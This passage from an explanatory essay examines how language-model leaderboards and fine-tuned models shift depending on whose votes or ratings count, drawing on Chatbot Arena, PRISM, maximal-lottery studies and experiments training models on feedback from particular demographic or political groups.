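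Chatbot Arena's 23% is far above the 3% chance calculated earlier for an evenly divided electorate that loses 1% of its members at random. The 3% is an average over all the leads that coin tosses can produce, and most of those are much larger than the lead in Chatbot Arena.

The worst case is the right test when someone is trying to change the result. Huang and her co-authors cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. A swap between two nearly tied models hardly matters to ordinary users, because voters like both about equally, but it may matter a good deal more to the companies that make the models.

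### Rankings by different groups of people

To leave a group of people out of the data, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the backgrounds and values of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening question, and the participant rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The data include samples of 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom that match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Few data sets record this much about their raters, which is why *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM in experiments on tailoring models to individual users.

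The models' ranking depended on where participants came from. Compared with its overall rank, palm-2 was four places lower among Americans, llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is chance, since the top ten also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. Some comes from the topics, which participants chose themselves. A model that handles controversy well does better where people raise controversial subjects.

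Kirk and her co-authors then tested what happens when only some people choose a model. They drew a sample of people, picked the model with the highest average rating in that sample, and calculated how well it suited everyone else. They repeated this many times with samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole population, and with samples of 100 from narrower groups, such as men only.

Smaller samples more often chose a worse model. In the United States, samples of men chose worse models for the population than mixed samples of the same size. Samples of white people appeared to do slightly better than mixed ones on average, but their choices left people who weren't white worse off. No model would have satisfied everyone, and even the most popular one was the first choice of at most 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside three others.

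A much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that model rankings differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models in pairs, and the results were weighted to match the census. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one, so they have some interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

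Small samples shift ranks by chance, so not all of the 2.8-place age difference reflects real disagreement. But the researchers recruited similar numbers in each group, so chance should affect all three figures about equally and can account for at most about 1.3 places. The rest is probably real.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best-liked model. It also came first in the older age groups, and would have stayed first overall if the young had been left out. A ranking based only on Americans aged 18 to 34 would have put Mistral's magistral-medium first, while those aged 55 and over ranked it fifth.

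### When the mixture of groups decides

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* how sensitive a rule can be to the proportions of two groups. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would beat the pick more than half the time on average. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

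In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3 and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, so their preferences form a cycle. The lottery gives the models the following chances for different mixtures of English and Spanish speakers.

| English speakers' share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
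|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In an electorate that is 51% English-speaking, adding Spanish speakers equal to about 4% of the existing members is enough to halve model 1's chance of being chosen. The lottery's probabilities change abruptly because the majority preference between models 1 and 3 reverses.

Khalaf and his co-authors propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the win rate in whichever group it serves worst. In the example, it picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. It then wins at least 40% of comparisons with any rival in either group, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. When they divided real Arena votes into four groups by the language of the question, the ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices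 over four models.

The robust lottery doesn't depend on how many people are in each group, so counting errors don't affect it. This makes the choice of which groups to list more important. If Spanish speakers were not on the list, model 1 would win every time, and adding them would change the result even if there were only a few.

### Training on one group's feedback

Companies also use people's ratings to fine-tune language models, which means training them further to produce more of the answers people prefer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much it matters whose ratings a company uses.

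Researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender, and fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, such as women and men. Another AI model scored the fine-tuned models for toxicity and emotional awareness, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. The same experiment also varied how people gave ratings and how the researchers combined them, so the effects of all three choices can be compared.

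| Change in the training data | Effect on the model's score |
|---|---|
| Liberal raters instead of conservative ones | emotional awareness up 0.049 |
| White raters instead of Black ones | emotional awareness up 0.046 |
| Women instead of men | toxicity down 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point one | toxicity down 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating instead of taking the majority's | toxicity down 0.084 |

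Keeping disagreements, rather than reducing them to a majority verdict, had more than twice the effect of replacing every man with a woman. One reason may be that members of the same group often disagreed with each other. The study covers only questions about gender, and its participants included relatively few conservatives and older people, so the relative size of the two effects could differ for other topics or participants.

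Political feedback can have larger effects. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on American opinion surveys. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were 10% Democrats and 90% Republicans. They then asked both copies 160 new questions, chosen because the parties disagree most on them.

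The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favoured more. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3% of questions for Qwen and 4% for Mistral. The simulated users always preferred whichever answer was most popular in their party, so they disagreed with fellow party members less than real people do.

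In another experiment with a smaller model, the researchers replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the general population. This narrowed the gap between the audiences step by step.

| Feedback from the general population | Gap between the audiences' shares of Democrats | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 points | 31.9% |
| A quarter | 60 points | 21.3% |
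| Half | 40 points | 16.9% |
| Three-quarters | 20 points | 10.0% |
| All | 0 points | 3.8% |

The last row shows roughly how much two copies differ by chance when their audiences have the same composition. Each point of difference between the audiences changes about another 0.35% of the answers. If this also holds for small differences, a one-point difference would change about half an answer out of 160 on average, while chance alone changes six. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each condition only once.

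The number of raters mattered as well as the mixture. With the same two audiences, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased the share of answers that differed from 20.6% to 32.9%. A scoring rule responds only to the mixture, but fine-tuning starts from a model that already has tendencies, and more feedback moves it further from them.

Users also choose which AI to use, so a model's character can affect who trains it. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Törnberg and his co-authors simulated 5,000 users and four models, each learning from its own users. If users cared enough about politics and the models learned quickly enough, small initial differences grew, much as an error in the starting electorate can grow when members vote on membership. The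 differences largely disappeared when every model learned from all the users together. The researchers acknowledge that pooling moves the political question to who counts as "all the users".

### Near ties and whole groups

The leaderboard study and the studies of raters test the flip condition, f × e > d, with very different values of f. On Chatbot Arena, a tiny f was enough because d was also tiny and the search picked the votes with the most effect. In the studies of raters, e is modest because the groups compared have ordinary disagreements among their members, but f is large because most or all of the people whose ratings count are replaced.

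A disputed group of about 1% falls between the two. Going by Ali and her co-authors' figures, if the effect is proportional to the group's share, adding one man for every 100 women to an all-female pool would raise the model's toxicity score by about 0.0003. A change that small would affect few decisions that weren't already almost tied. PRISM and the Prolific study record enough about their participants to test this directly, by gradually reducing one group's weight and noting when the leading model changes.

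A worst-case search can sometimes show that leaving out a group won't change the leader, even without any information about the voters. If removing 1% of the votes can't change the leader, whichever votes are chosen, then leaving out a group that cast 1% of them can't either. For MT-bench, the search found no 1% that would change the leader, so excluding one or two judges who cast that few votes would probably leave GPT-4 in first place. But finding a small set of votes that changes the leader doesn't mean that leaving out a group of similar size would. In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes can change the leader, but most random deletions of 575 don't.
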